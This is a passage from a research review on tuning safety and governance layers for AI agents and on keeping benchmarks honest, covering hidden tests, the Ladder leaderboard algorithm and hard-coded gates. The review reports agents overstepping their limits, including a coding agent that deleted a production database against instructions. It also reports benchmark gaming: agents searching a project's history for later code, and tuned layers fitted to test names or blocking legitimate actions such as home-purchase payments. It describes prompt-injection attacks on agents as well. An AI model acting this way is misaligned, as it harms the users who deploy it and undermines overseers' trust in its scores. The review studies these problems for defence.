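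Withholding the tasks from reviewers makes sense because reading them makes bad rules look reasonable. A reviewer who knows only how the shop works will wonder why a rule blocks `vip_payouts_old.csv`, but one who has just read about eight thefts involving that file may well approve the rule.

The shop's file rule and phrase rule both fail this test. The payee rule passes, because rewording the attack doesn't change which account receives the refund. The ban on all refunds also passes, because no rewording gets a refund past it. Renaming and rewording can therefore expose rules that are too narrow, but developers have to measure utility to find rules that are too broad.

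### Keeping the scores apart

EvoSafeHarness gives the Designer three separate results: utility, the success rate of direct attacks and the success rate of indirect attacks. Utility is reported separately because a Designer given only attack results would learn to refuse everything.

The two attack rates are kept separate because the attacks need different checks. In an indirect attack, the user's request is honest, so the layer can compare each action with it. If the user asked to buy shares and the agent is about to sell them, the layer can block the sale without finding the injected instruction. In a direct attack, the user makes the harmful request, so the action matches the request and the layer has to judge it against the policy. Most of the attacks that still succeeded after tuning were direct in the file system (43 of 57) but indirect in finance (24 of 41), so the Designer could not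 tell from a pooled figure which check to work on.

EvoSafeHarness still needs a single number to rank versions, and it uses utility minus the attack success rate. The table applies this formula, the Criticizer's test and a selection rule from another system to the shop's four edits. With no edit, the formula gives 65.

| Edit | Utility minus attack success | Survives renaming and rewording | Raises safety without lowering utility |
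|---|---|---|---|
| File rule | 69 | No | Yes |
| Refund ban | 70 | Yes | No |
| Payee rule | 74.5 | Yes | No |
| Phrase rule | 80 | No | Yes |

The phrase rule has the lowest attack success rate and the joint highest utility, so no way of combining the two scores could rank it below the payee rule, and the Criticizer has to remove it. Once the Criticizer rejects the phrase rule and the file rule, the formula picks the payee rule. In this example at least, tuning with safeguards produces the same edit as the change rule.

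The selection rule in the last column comes from *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), whose system accepts an edit only if safety rises and utility does not fall. Applied strictly to the shop, this would reject the payee rule because of one customer with an expired card, and accept both shortcuts unless another check caught them. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a looser limit, under which a version must keep at least 80% of the original's successes on each measure of utility. The refund ban would pass, since it keeps 158 of the shop's 170 successes.

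Liu and colleagues avoid some of this trouble through the design of their test cases. Each case combines a legitimate task with an attack, and it counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and the attack fails. A layer that refuses everything therefore scores zero. A ban on one type of request would still raise the score if most legitimate tasks in the benchmark did not involve that type of request.

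### What the tuned layers achieved

EvoSafeHarness reduced the average success rate of direct attacks on held-out tasks from 50.9% to 12.6%, and of indirect attacks from 40.4% to 7.4%, across the fifteen combinations of model and domain. Average utility fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. Progent's attack success rates were similar, but its utility was 23 points lower. The improvement was statistically significant in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, Sonnet 4.6 already resisted nearly all attacks.

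Some results were worse than the averages. In the file system, 74.3% of direct attacks still succeeded against DeepSeek V4-Flash. Three kinds of harm, including scams aimed at a finance firm's clients, were exactly as common with the tuned layers as without them. In those cases the agent was allowed to perform the action, such as emailing a named client, and the harm was in the message's content. The search found no check that could distinguish these messages from legitimate ones.

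Li and colleagues also ran a layer tuned on AgentDojo, without changes, on AgentDyn, which includes tools and workflows that were not part of the search. No attacks succeeded on either benchmark, and utility was 82.8% on AgentDojo and 75.0% on AgentDyn. This is evidence that the layer does not rely on rules tied to AgentDojo's file or tool names. It shows less about other kinds of attack, since both benchmarks test indirect prompt injection. A separate test used an attacking model that revised its attempts after each failure. With 16 attempts per task, attack success rose only from 10.7% to 17.9%, though those percentages could come from as few as 28 tasks.

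The contents of the layers are also reassuring. For each domain, the system ran five independent searches, one per model, and all five produced the same central check. In finance it was a record of trades and payments that reveals harmful sequences, and in telecom it was a limit on which customers' records a caller can reach. A careful policy might contain either rule. The searches shared a domain and its test tasks, which weakens the evidence from their agreement, but rules written to fit individual tests would probably have varied more.

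The searches also deleted rules. Early versions often blocked one route at a time, and later versions replaced several of these blocks with a single rule about where sensitive data may go. In one telecom search, the Designer removed a general safety instruction because it lowered utility by 10 points and stopped no attack that the other checks had missed.

### Whether the safeguards made the difference

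Li and colleagues compared EvoSafeHarness with Meta-Harness, a general system for improving an agent's harness, which they adapted to safety. They used Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark that covers many kinds of unsafe behaviour, with GLM-5.2 as the agent's model. EvoSafeHarness scored 61.9 on held-out tasks and Meta-Harness scored 47.3. By the same formula, the undefended agent scores 52.0, so tuning without the safeguards did worse than leaving the agent alone. But the two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the Criticizer's contribution.

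A second experiment removed only the Criticizer, using Kimi-K2.5 as the agent's model.

| Domain | Search score, with / without Criticizer | Held-out score, with / without | Rules tied to literal names, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 / 65 | 69.0 / 50.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Telecom | 85 / 95 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 0 / 1 |
| File system | 35 / 45 | 81.4 / 50.5 | 2 / 4 |

Without the Criticizer, the layers did as well or better on the tasks used for tuning but lost an average of 19.5 points on the held-out tasks. In telecom, the higher score on the tuning tasks came from a rule that protected personal data only when the agent called either of two tools by name, so an equally capable tool with another name would have bypassed it.

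The last column comes from a code audit that compares EvoSafeHarness with and without the Criticizer and does not cover Meta-Harness. Li and colleagues report more than twice as many rules tied to literal benchmark tokens in one version as in the other, but the totals are five and two. Finance had no such rules in either version and still lost 18.6 points, so they cannot explain that loss. Some of the gap may be luck, because Li and colleagues ran one search for each entry. When they changed only the model that played the Designer, average attack success ranged from 5.2% to 17.6%.

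The file-system search gives a better reason to review rules before scoring them. Even without a Criticizer, the Designer identified that one of its rules depended on file names. It then wrote two versions that blocked the same action whatever the file was called. These did no better on the search tasks and needed more checks, so the tie-break, which favoured fewer checks, selected the fragile rule.

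### Tuning on a few tasks, or on each task once

SHE tunes on far fewer tasks. Qu and colleagues took the first 200 tasks of Agent-SafetyBench and used 15 of them to improve the layer. Each of the 15 tasks ran twice under six conditions, one without an attack and five with different types of attack. After each round, GPT-5.5 diagnosed the failures, traced each to a part of the layer (the system prompt, the rules, a memory of past failures or the tool permissions) and proposed a limited edit to that part. Another check rejected edits that would exploit the evaluator or remove a capability without good reason. In 20 rounds, the system accepted only five updates.

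On the other 185 tasks, the attack success rate was 34.6% with no defence and 5.5% with the tuned layer. The layer already had a rate of 8.6% before tuning, so most of the reduction came from the starting version. Tuning did more for utility under attack, which rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. Qu and colleagues call these results "held-in" because the tasks belong to the benchmark used for tuning. GPT-5.5 both edited the layer and judged the runs, so the edits may be fitted to its own criteria for safe behaviour. AgentHarm, a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4o, provides better evidence. On that benchmark, the harm score was 19.8% with the starting version and 9.8% with the tuned layer.

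The results in Evolution Under Fire call for more caution. Its search reduced attack success on AgentDyn from 50.4% to 3.0% without lowering the agent's utility under attack, but the final figure comes from the same 560 attack cases that guided the search. The system scans new versions for benchmark identifiers and copied attack text, but this does not replace testing on a held-out set.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, object that repeatedly returning to the same tasks does not resemble deployment, where tasks arrive once and feedback comes afterwards. Their system processes 1,024 tasks in a fixed order and handles each one before receiving its result, so the result can influence only later tasks. The lessons it stores omit the benchmark's name, the task identifier and the exact sample. A fixed version of the layer had unsafe outcomes on 28.4% of the tasks and completed 43.8%,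 while the version that learned had unsafe outcomes on 14.0% and completed 76.1%.

This order prevents the system from improving its score on a task by learning that task's answer, but the system can still learn patterns that the tasks share, since the security tasks in the sequence come from only six scenarios. The system also receives the benchmark's official verdict after every task. A real shop has no such scorer and may not learn about a misdirected refund until a customer complains.

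### Filtering edits and mixing benchmarks

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the safeguard in the instructions to the model that writes the edits. HarnessCompass improves coding agents rather than safety layers, but its filter would work for either. An edit may not name a particular task, test or private function, and code may not branch on words that occur only in particular tasks. Each lesson must state when it applies, in terms that the agent can check on an unfamiliar task. Before writing anything, the model must apply the test "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?" Another rule keeps advice out of executable code, because there it would depend on a guess about when it is relevant.

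HarnessCompass tuned on 50 tasks and held out another 450. The untuned agent solved 51.6% of the held-out tasks. Tuning with the filter raised this to 58.4%, but the experiment did not run the same tuning process without the filter, so some of the gain may come from tuning alone. The developers then kept the filter and added the agent's own comments on where its tools had fallen short. The score on the tuning tasks rose from 62% to 66%, but the held-out score fell to 55.8%, so edits that passed the filter had still fitted the harness to the tuning tasks. Adding a step that merged two separately tuned versions and removed redundant or task-specific edits raised the held-out score to 60.4%.

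Another safeguard is to tune on several benchmarks at once, so that a rule about one benchmark's file names helps with only a small part of the search set. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tested this on general agents. Each round used 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, after which the model rewrote its own harness. Xu also limited how much code each round could add because, in early trials without a limit, harnesses had accumulated patterns that held only for individual tasks.

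The gains were modest. Two strong models improved by about 5 points on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks. A weaker one gained 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, and another lost 9.2. On five benchmarks not used in tuning, the harness from one of the strong models gained an average of 12.5 points, but nearly all of that came from one benchmark, where the untuned agent kept crashing on long outputs. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could also be due to chance. Xu notes that other studies have found that gains from tuning shrink or vanish on new tasks.

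Mixing benchmarks did not prevent harmful edits either. Xu's system accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it scored better than the old one. In a later stage, a strong model added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible, and its score on that benchmark fell from 47 to 38. The system had rerun 20 old tasks to guard against such damage, but none came from that category. A governance layer's developers would need to rerun at least one legitimate case for every type of request the policy allows.

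Mixing benchmarks also conflicts with the main argument for tuning. If finance and telecom need different rules, a search that rewards only what helps in both may discard the trade record and the limit on callers' access. The shop would do better to mix several independently written benchmarks about refunds and customer records than to add tests about computer files.

### What can still get through

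By default, EvoSafeHarness uses the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Designer, Analyzer and Criticizer. Giving the Criticizer a fresh context removes the Designer's arguments, but not the blind spots that the two roles share. The audit in the experiment without the Criticizer had a similar weakness, because Sonnet 4.6 counted the rules tied to literal names and had also been the Criticizer in the version that used one. Any such rule that it tended to overlook would have been missing from both the review and the count. Even if nobody shows the model the tasks, it may also have seen them in training. Having a person or another company's model do the audit would be an easy improvement.

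Benchmark information can also enter through the domain specification. The Criticizer accepts a literal name if the specification justifies it, so its independence depends on who wrote the specification and what they had read. In Li and colleagues' description of the algorithm, the specification includes the benchmark adapter and the manifests of the training tasks. A Criticizer that reads these learns something about the benchmark, though it may not see the tasks themselves. The layers on DecodingTrust-Agent can also read "task and threat metadata" while they run. If that metadata differs between attacks and legitimate tasks, it could act as a label, which a strict boundary would keep out of the core.

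Even a perfect Criticizer would not show whether a rule is right. One tuned finance layer blocks the second step whenever the agent sells an asset and pays an outside account, because the two together can drain a customer's savings. The rule survives renaming, but people also sell shares to pay for a house. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark contains no such case, so the score did not penalize the layer for blocking such payments.

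SHE learned a similar rule from a task in which a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app. The benchmark counts installing the app as unsafe, so the tuned layer now lets the agent recommend apps but not install them. That would be a sensible policy for some companies, but it would disable a feature that customers had paid for if the company sold a phone assistant. The rule names no task, would apply to any app and would pass every filter described here, even though it is a policy decision by the benchmark's creators.

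As Zhu and colleagues point out, fixed filters catch only the shortcuts that someone anticipated, and adding tasks leaves the benchmark's shared format in place. Developers can partly close the remaining gap by combining tuning with the change rule, letting the search propose rules but requiring a policy clause for each one before it reaches the live system. The payee rule has such a clause, but the rule about selling and paying probably does not, so the policy's owner would have to decide whether customers may sell shares to buy a house.

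## The case for hidden, renewed and independent tests

The change rule and the Criticizer both depend on developers to police their own edits, and a buyer choosing between two governance layers can rarely check that they did. Supporters of a third view assume that developers will respond to any score that affects their sales or reputation, whatever rules they adopt. They conclude that the test itself should provide the protection. If developers can raise a score only by improving the system, paying close attention to it does no harm.

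Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that a benchmark's creators are responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one benchmark without them is much easier than checking every agent for them. They consider the problem worse for agents than for language models, because agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks and a developer can write knowledge of those tasks straight into the agent's code. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many of these benchmarks.

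### Matching the held-out tasks to the claim

Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general a system is claimed to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the tasks used to build it. For a system that handles one fixed kind of problem, such as school arithmetic, new samples of that kind are enough. For a system that does one task in a changing world, such as booking flights, the samples should include changed conditions, such as a redesigned airline website. A system for a whole domain, such as using the web, should be tested on tasks its developers have never seen, and a fully general system on entire domains they have never seen.

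For the shop, new samples would be more of the familiar refund requests, and changed conditions might be a new returns form or payment provider. A test of the whole domain would include kinds of request absent from the search set, such as changes of delivery address. Because returns forms change, familiar refund cases alone would be too weak a test, but the shop does not need to show that its layer could also run a clinic's appointment desk.

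Of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, five met the standard for held-out test sets at their level of generality. These were the only benchmark at the narrowest level, three of the six for single tasks and one of the eight for whole domains. Neither of the two general benchmarks met it. The count is generous, because a stated plan to add a suitable held-out set was enough to qualify. Seven benchmarks had neither a held-out set nor a plan for one.

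One of the benchmarks, WebArena, has 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The agent at the top of its leaderboard, STeP, completed 35.8%, over 10 percentage points more than the next best. Its developers had written routines for the benchmark's specific tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. That works until the site changes its address format, and an agent may need dozens of such routines for one task. If each has a 1% chance of failing, a task that uses 30 will fail about 26% of the time. On an unfamiliar website, none of the routines would help. Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse STeP's developers of cheating, since the developers had set out to write routines for tasks known in advance. But the leaderboard misled anyone who read the score as a measure of how well the agent could use the web.

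Agent research in 2026 follows the rule unevenly. Li and colleagues' held-out tasks show whether a tuned layer can handle new tasks of the same kind, and their trial on AgentDyn supports a somewhat broader claim. *Evolution Under Fire* takes its final result from the cases that had guided the search, so that result supports no claim about new tasks.

Some organisations that run benchmarks are also changing their methods. A draft from MLCommons (2026), a nonprofit industry consortium, defines maturity levels for agent benchmarks. The levels start at "research grade", and each higher level adds more principles. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publishes an index for models that make decisions. It includes a private dataset and checks whether a decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded.

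### Hidden prompts and the rules around them

Even a well-matched held-out set loses its value once developers can read it. Agents can exploit public material too. The US standards agency NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, caught agents searching a project's history for later versions of the code.

MLCommons' AILuminate is a well-documented example of a hidden test. It measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy. It does not test tool calls, so it does not cover the shop's refund agent. It also tests a guardrail only as part of a complete chatbot. But its rules could apply to a test of governance layers with little change.

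According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts for the official test. The two sets don't overlap, but MLCommons balanced them so that a system should score about the same on both. Developers can see the verdict on every practice prompt and, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, run the practice set offline as often as they like. After an official test, they receive only a report of grades, without a list of the prompts their system failed. The model that judges the answers is also private.

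MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice prompts. A developer who does should score higher on the practice set than on the official one. But because both sets come from the same pool, a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark would raise both scores.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish practice results, so a developer cannot advertise a practice result that is better than its official one. MLCommons also decides which systems to include in its public results. Its announced policy is to give developers notice and a practice test before including their systems.

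Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, set out the grounds for disqualification:

- MLCommons may exclude a system whose developers used techniques likely to raise the score without making the system correspondingly safer. For example, they may not study the hazard categories and tune the system to refuse those topics selectively.
- An advertised system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested. If its developers add a new system prompt, they must present it as untested.
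- Anyone who publishes a result from a retired version must label it obsolete.

MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers. It can restrict the use of its trademarks, publish a correction or ban a system permanently, even for an accidental violation.

AILuminate does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused everything could earn the top grade. The rule on selective refusal has to compensate for this gap. A test of governance layers can avoid depending on such a rule by also scoring legitimate tasks, as AgentDojo does.

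AILuminate relies more on withholding details than on limiting attempts. Ghosh and colleagues list a strict cap on evaluations per developer among the safeguards version 1.0 had not adopted. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, does limit how often participants can resubmit.

Hidden prompts also have to reach the system under test, which often runs on its developer's own servers. MLCommons asks developers not to record the prompts, because recorded prompts can end up in training data by accident. This is awkward for a governance layer, which is supposed to log every proposal and verdict. The shop would have to delete those logs after an official test or let the tester keep them. Google DeepMind (2026) is trying a technical solution with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and two other organisations, running confidential benchmarks on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside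 a privacy-preserving environment.

### Renewal and outside testers

Even hidden tests become less useful over time, as systems improve until nearly all of them pass and attackers change their methods. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) describes a system that the consortium is building during 2026 for replacing AILuminate's prompts. Prompts will be changed in response to measurements rather than on a fixed schedule. The warning signs include prompts that no longer separate safer systems from less safe ones, scores bunched near the maximum, and groups of prompts whose scores have begun to rise and fall together. The method draws on item response theory, which examiners use to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

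When MLCommons retires prompts, it will recalculate the balance of hazards, difficulty and language across the whole set. It will use any gaps to specify new prompts, and it has reserve prompts ready to replace the retired ones. Each prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when, how and why.

A governance layer's developers should keep some test cases that no longer distinguish between systems, in a separate set that every release must pass. If all current versions of the shop's core block a particular theft, that case doesn't help rank them, but a later edit might let the theft through again.

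MLCommons supports its approach with scores from BenchRisk, a framework that rates benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail. Among 26 AI benchmarks, the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which introduced BenchRisk, says that an earlier MLCommons benchmark inspired the framework and that work on AILuminate supplied many more of its failure modes, although MLCommons calls the framework independent. This gave AILuminate an advantage, much as a system has an advantage on a benchmark its developers used for tuning, so its lead is less informative than the low median.

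Renewing tests does not help if the new cases merely repeat the old approach. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed tests overstated the protection several defences gave, compared with tests that adapt to the system.

Governments have begun to commission hidden tests of their own. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, its first benchmark from a partnership with a US government evaluation centre at NIST. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale has tested about 30 leading models on it. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale kept the data private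 for that reason.

### What the scores still give away

Scores on a hidden test still carry information about its cases. Suppose a developer rewords the core's prompt slightly, runs the hidden test and keeps the change if the score rises. After a hundred rounds, the prompt contains the changes that happened to suit those cases, although the developer has never read any of them.

If a developer writes *k* versions before seeing any results, the damage is small. For *n* hidden cases, the chance that any measured failure rate differs from its true value by more than *ε* is at most

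2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

With 400 cases and 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 6.8 percentage points for one version and 11.5 for a thousand. The formula no longer applies once earlier scores influence later versions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that under ordinary scoring the worst-case error then grows with the square root of *k*, so four times as many submissions can double it.

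Their remedy starts from an observation that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle: researchers care only whether they have beaten the previous best. A leaderboard can therefore withhold every other result. In Blum and Hardt's algorithm, called the Ladder, lower rates are better:

```
best = infinity
for each submission:
    rate = share of hidden cases that end badly
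    if rate < best - margin:
        best = rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of margin
    publish best
```

In this example, an outside tester holds 400 hidden cases for the shop, half of them attacks, and sets the margin at 2 percentage points. A case ends badly if an attack succeeds or a legitimate task fails.

| Submission | Cases that end badly | True result | Needed for an update | Published |
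|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original core | 72 | 18% | Any result | 18% |
| 2. File rule | 71 | 17.75% | Below 16% | 18% |
| 3. Reworded prompt | 68 | 17% | Below 16% | 18% |
| 4. Payee rule | 53 | 13.25% | Below 16% | 14% |
| 5. Payee rule with a fix for expired cards | 50 | 12.5% | Below 12% | 14% |

The file rule gains only one case, by luck, and the developer never learns of it. The reworded prompt's four-case gain may also be luck, but ordinary scoring would have encouraged the developer to keep it. The payee rule's gain easily exceeds the margin. The published figure starts at 18% and can fall at most eight times, however many versions the developer submits, and the developer learns little about the hidden cases from a result of "no change".

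The drawback is that a real improvement can be too small to appear, as with the fifth submission, which corrects a fault for three customers. Blum and Hardt offer a second version of the Ladder that sets the margin from the data. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each case and requires an improvement of more than *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. If the reworded prompt fixed 14 cases and broke 10, its gain of 1 point would fall short of the required 1.2, and the published figure would stay the same. The fix for expired cards helps three customers and harms nobody, so it needs only 0.43 points. It gains 0.75, so the published figure rises. Blum and Hardt call this version a heuristic because its statistical test assumes that earlier results did not influence the submission.

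For the version with a fixed margin, they prove that the worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. With the shop's 400 cases, five submissions and a 2-point margin, their theorem allows an error of 69 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 12,000 cases, as in AILuminate's hidden set, it still allows 14 points. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives a randomised version that needs about 5.7 times as many cases to halve the error bound, compared with roughly 8 times for the original.

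These are worst-case bounds, and ordinary developers probably do much less damage. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition through the second version of the Ladder. The rankings barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. But that competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable, and is weaker evidence of how well it corrects overfitting.

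The Ladder also depends on identifying who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that it handles many submissions from one account well, but that the number of hidden cases it requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An outside tester would therefore have to count all of a company's teams and products as one participant.

A company can use the same idea internally. The shop, for example, could keep its hidden cases on a server that developers cannot read and have the server report only improvements that clear the margin. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who consult a held-out set only to check for a clear improvement are in effect already following the Ladder, which may explain why reused test sets sometimes remain more reliable than theory predicts.

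### What secrecy costs

Keeping a benchmark's tasks and scorer secret stops outsiders from finding faults in them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular open benchmarks. Seven had faults in how they judged success, and seven had faults in the tasks themselves. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent that returned empty responses succeeded 38% of the time and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer accepted doing nothing as correct. A governance layer that blocked every action would benefit from the same fault.

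Benchmark owners can reduce this drawback while keeping the test set hidden. NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks. Where tasks must stay private, it suggests disclosing the test settings and the method of checking for cheating. MLCommons likewise wants its methods for managing prompts to be open while the prompts stay confidential.

Renewal makes scores harder to compare over time. Under MLCommons' guidelines, official AILuminate results are comparable only if they come from the same version and language. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 as current tests, and their predecessors, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1, among 14 "legacy" evaluations. If the shop's failure rate rises from 12% to 15% after a renewal, the core may have become worse or the test may have become harder. The shop can find out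 by running its old frozen build on the new test.

AILuminate's grades partly avoid the problem because most are relative. A "Good" system gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system, which MLCommons chooses from the safest small open models. New prompts affect both systems, so the grade keeps roughly the same meaning until the reference changes. When MLCommons adopts a safer reference, an unchanged chatbot can drop a grade.

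Finally, everyone has to trust the test's owner. Employees of AI companies help to develop AILuminate, and its sponsors could have their systems included in the first public results. MLCommons, which owns the test, answers that its directors have a legal duty to its mission, that it defines tests through an open process and that several outside suppliers write the prompts. Governments face the same suspicion. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warnings that a secret US framework for evaluating models could give some companies a head start. A company that knows the criteria can prepare for them, even if it never sees a test item.

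The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, publishes its testing policy in *ARC Prize Verified* so that outsiders can audit its methods. They still cannot check whether the hidden tasks are fair. A test owner could make this possible by publishing each hidden set after retiring it. Outsiders would find any faults late, but they could then correct old results and judge whether to trust the owner's next test.

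## The case against resting assurance on benchmark scores

Even a hidden test with fresh cases and an honest owner covers only the situations its creators thought of, and it measures outcomes without showing how the system reached them. People who hold the fourth view would therefore base assurance on rules the model cannot override, records that trace each decision to a rule, and evidence from the system's use.

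Benchmarks are still worth running because a bad result can be conclusive. One stolen refund proves that a shop's payee check has a hole, but 200 blocked attacks don't prove that it has none. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a synthesis of research on governing agents, lists four common errors, including treating benchmark success as a proxy for trustworthy behaviour and treating runtime guardrails as sufficient by themselves.

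### Asking the model or enforcing the rule

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) sorts policies by how precise they are and enforcement by how dependable it is. Hard enforcement is ordinary code that gives the same verdict every time, such as a check on who may delete a database. Soft enforcement relies on a model's judgement. Baracaldo calls it "Pretty Please" when developers write a rule into a prompt and hope the model obeys. Access controls could have prevented one incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

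Better models have not removed the problem. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made calls that broke the policy in over 98% of threat cases when it had not seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when it had. A second model that checks the agent's calls from outside is still soft enforcement, and adding one did not help much by itself. Three such guards, none trained on the policies, let violations through in 10% to 17% of cases, and a specially trained guard still let through about 8%.

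### The Santander experiment

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), a paper from the Santander banking group's AI Lab, compares a written policy with hard gates outside the model. The researchers generated 300 synthetic banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. Each case has a risk score and a completeness score between 0 and 1, an amount of money, and up to five warning flags for issues such as money laundering. The system has to approve the case, approve it conditionally, escalate it, defer it or decline it, and give reasons.

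In the text-only version, Llama 3.1 70B reads the policy in its prompt and decides every case. The mechanical version adds four controls:

- Hard gates decide clear cases from the data. For example, they decline a case with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag, and defer one with completeness below 0.15, before the model sees it. Another gate overrides the model afterwards if completeness is below 0.3.
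- A text check rejects reasons that are very short or repetitive. After two failed retries, the system escalates the case.
- A separate step generates three candidate decisions before the model scores them, so the model cannot drop an option from consideration.
- The system seals the random seed for that step until scoring is over, so the model cannot adjust its scores to it.

Both versions ran under four conditions, with 300 cases per version in each condition. The first condition used the original cases. The others raised the risk scores, removed information, or moved cases close to the gates' thresholds.

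A deferral passes a case to a person, who needs to know what is missing and why it matters. The Cosmetic Deadlock Rate measures how often deferrals fail to explain this. A checklist gives each deferral a specificity score *s* and an explanation score *e*, both between 0 and 1, and the deferral counts as empty if either is below 0.3:

Cosmetic Deadlock Rate = (deferrals with *s* < 0.3 or *e* < 0.3) / (all deferrals)

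The experiment measured task accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every decision matches the correct label and about 0 when decisions match no better than chance.

| Condition | Empty deferrals, text-only / gates | MCC, text-only / gates |
|---|---|---|
| Original cases | 27.3% / 7.4% | 0.433 / 0.884 |
| Higher risk scores | 50.0% / 13.5% | 0.437 / 0.830 |
| Information removed | 45.3% / 8.8% | 0.204 / 0.285 |
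| Cases near thresholds | 46.5% / 25.6% | 0.294 / 0.534 |

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González treat the third row as their central finding. When information was missing, the gated version's accuracy collapsed, but it still produced few empty deferrals. They conclude that accuracy cannot be used as a measure of governance and that banks should measure the two separately.

### A governance metric that a template can satisfy

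Much of the improvement comes from the scoring. A deferral written by a gate gets full marks without going through the checklist, on the grounds that its template cites the exact threshold. With the gates in place, about 41% of the model's own deferrals were empty, compared with 27.3% in the text-only version. The overall rate of empty deferrals was 7.4%, so the gates must have written roughly four in five of the deferrals. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González disclose the scoring convention and attribute the gain to the gates, not to better writing by the model.

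The difference in empty deferrals on the original cases may also be due to chance. It is not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.162), and the text-only version deferred so rarely that its 27.3% rate could be three empty deferrals out of eleven. The difference is significant only in the condition with information removed.

The checklist is easy to satisfy because it awards points for features such as a number, a causal connective or a minimum length. The paper's example of an empty deferral, which says that the case is complex and that "additional information may be needed", scores 0.25 for specificity. Adding the word "specifically" would raise the score by 0.1 to 0.35, and the deferral would no longer count as empty.

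The paper's example of a gate's template contains the word "specifically" and gives completeness as 0.112 against a minimum of 0.15. The figures are more useful than the model's vague text, but the template doesn't name the missing document. A bank that set its developers a target for the Cosmetic Deadlock Rate would probably get more templates like this one, and its reviewers would still have to work out which document to ask for.

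The accuracy figures need similar care because the formula for the correct labels uses risk thresholds, flags and completeness, which the gates also use. This gives the gates an advantage. The experimenters also fixed the labels before they removed any information. Completeness averages 0.52 in the original cases, and the removal cuts it by 30% to 70%, so a typical case drops below 0.3 and a gate defers or escalates it. That is probably the right response to a file with missing documents, but the label still reflects the full file, so the scorer may count the decision as an error. The labels therefore partly explain why the results show good governance but poor accuracy.

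The argument for gates still holds because it does not depend on these metrics. Given the same data, a gate makes the same decision regardless of how the case is worded, and the log records which threshold it applied. When the experimenters reordered the fields and softened the language about risk, 33.3% of decisions changed in the text-only version and 26.0% in the gated one. The gates decided only about a third of the original cases, and the model's decisions on the rest could still change with the wording.

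### Narrow coverage and overfitting

A governance layer can score perfectly on one benchmark and poorly on another. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, tested a governance layer called Nous, which combines 46 fixed rules with a language model that judges actions and a final check on files and sequences of commands. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of crimes such as fraud and harassment, Nous caught all 176 harmful cases and raised no false alarms on 176 harmless ones. On AgentDojo's injection tasks, which Zhang and Jiang treat as harm to whoever deploys the agent, Nous stopped 4 of 27, and the fixed rules alone stopped 1.

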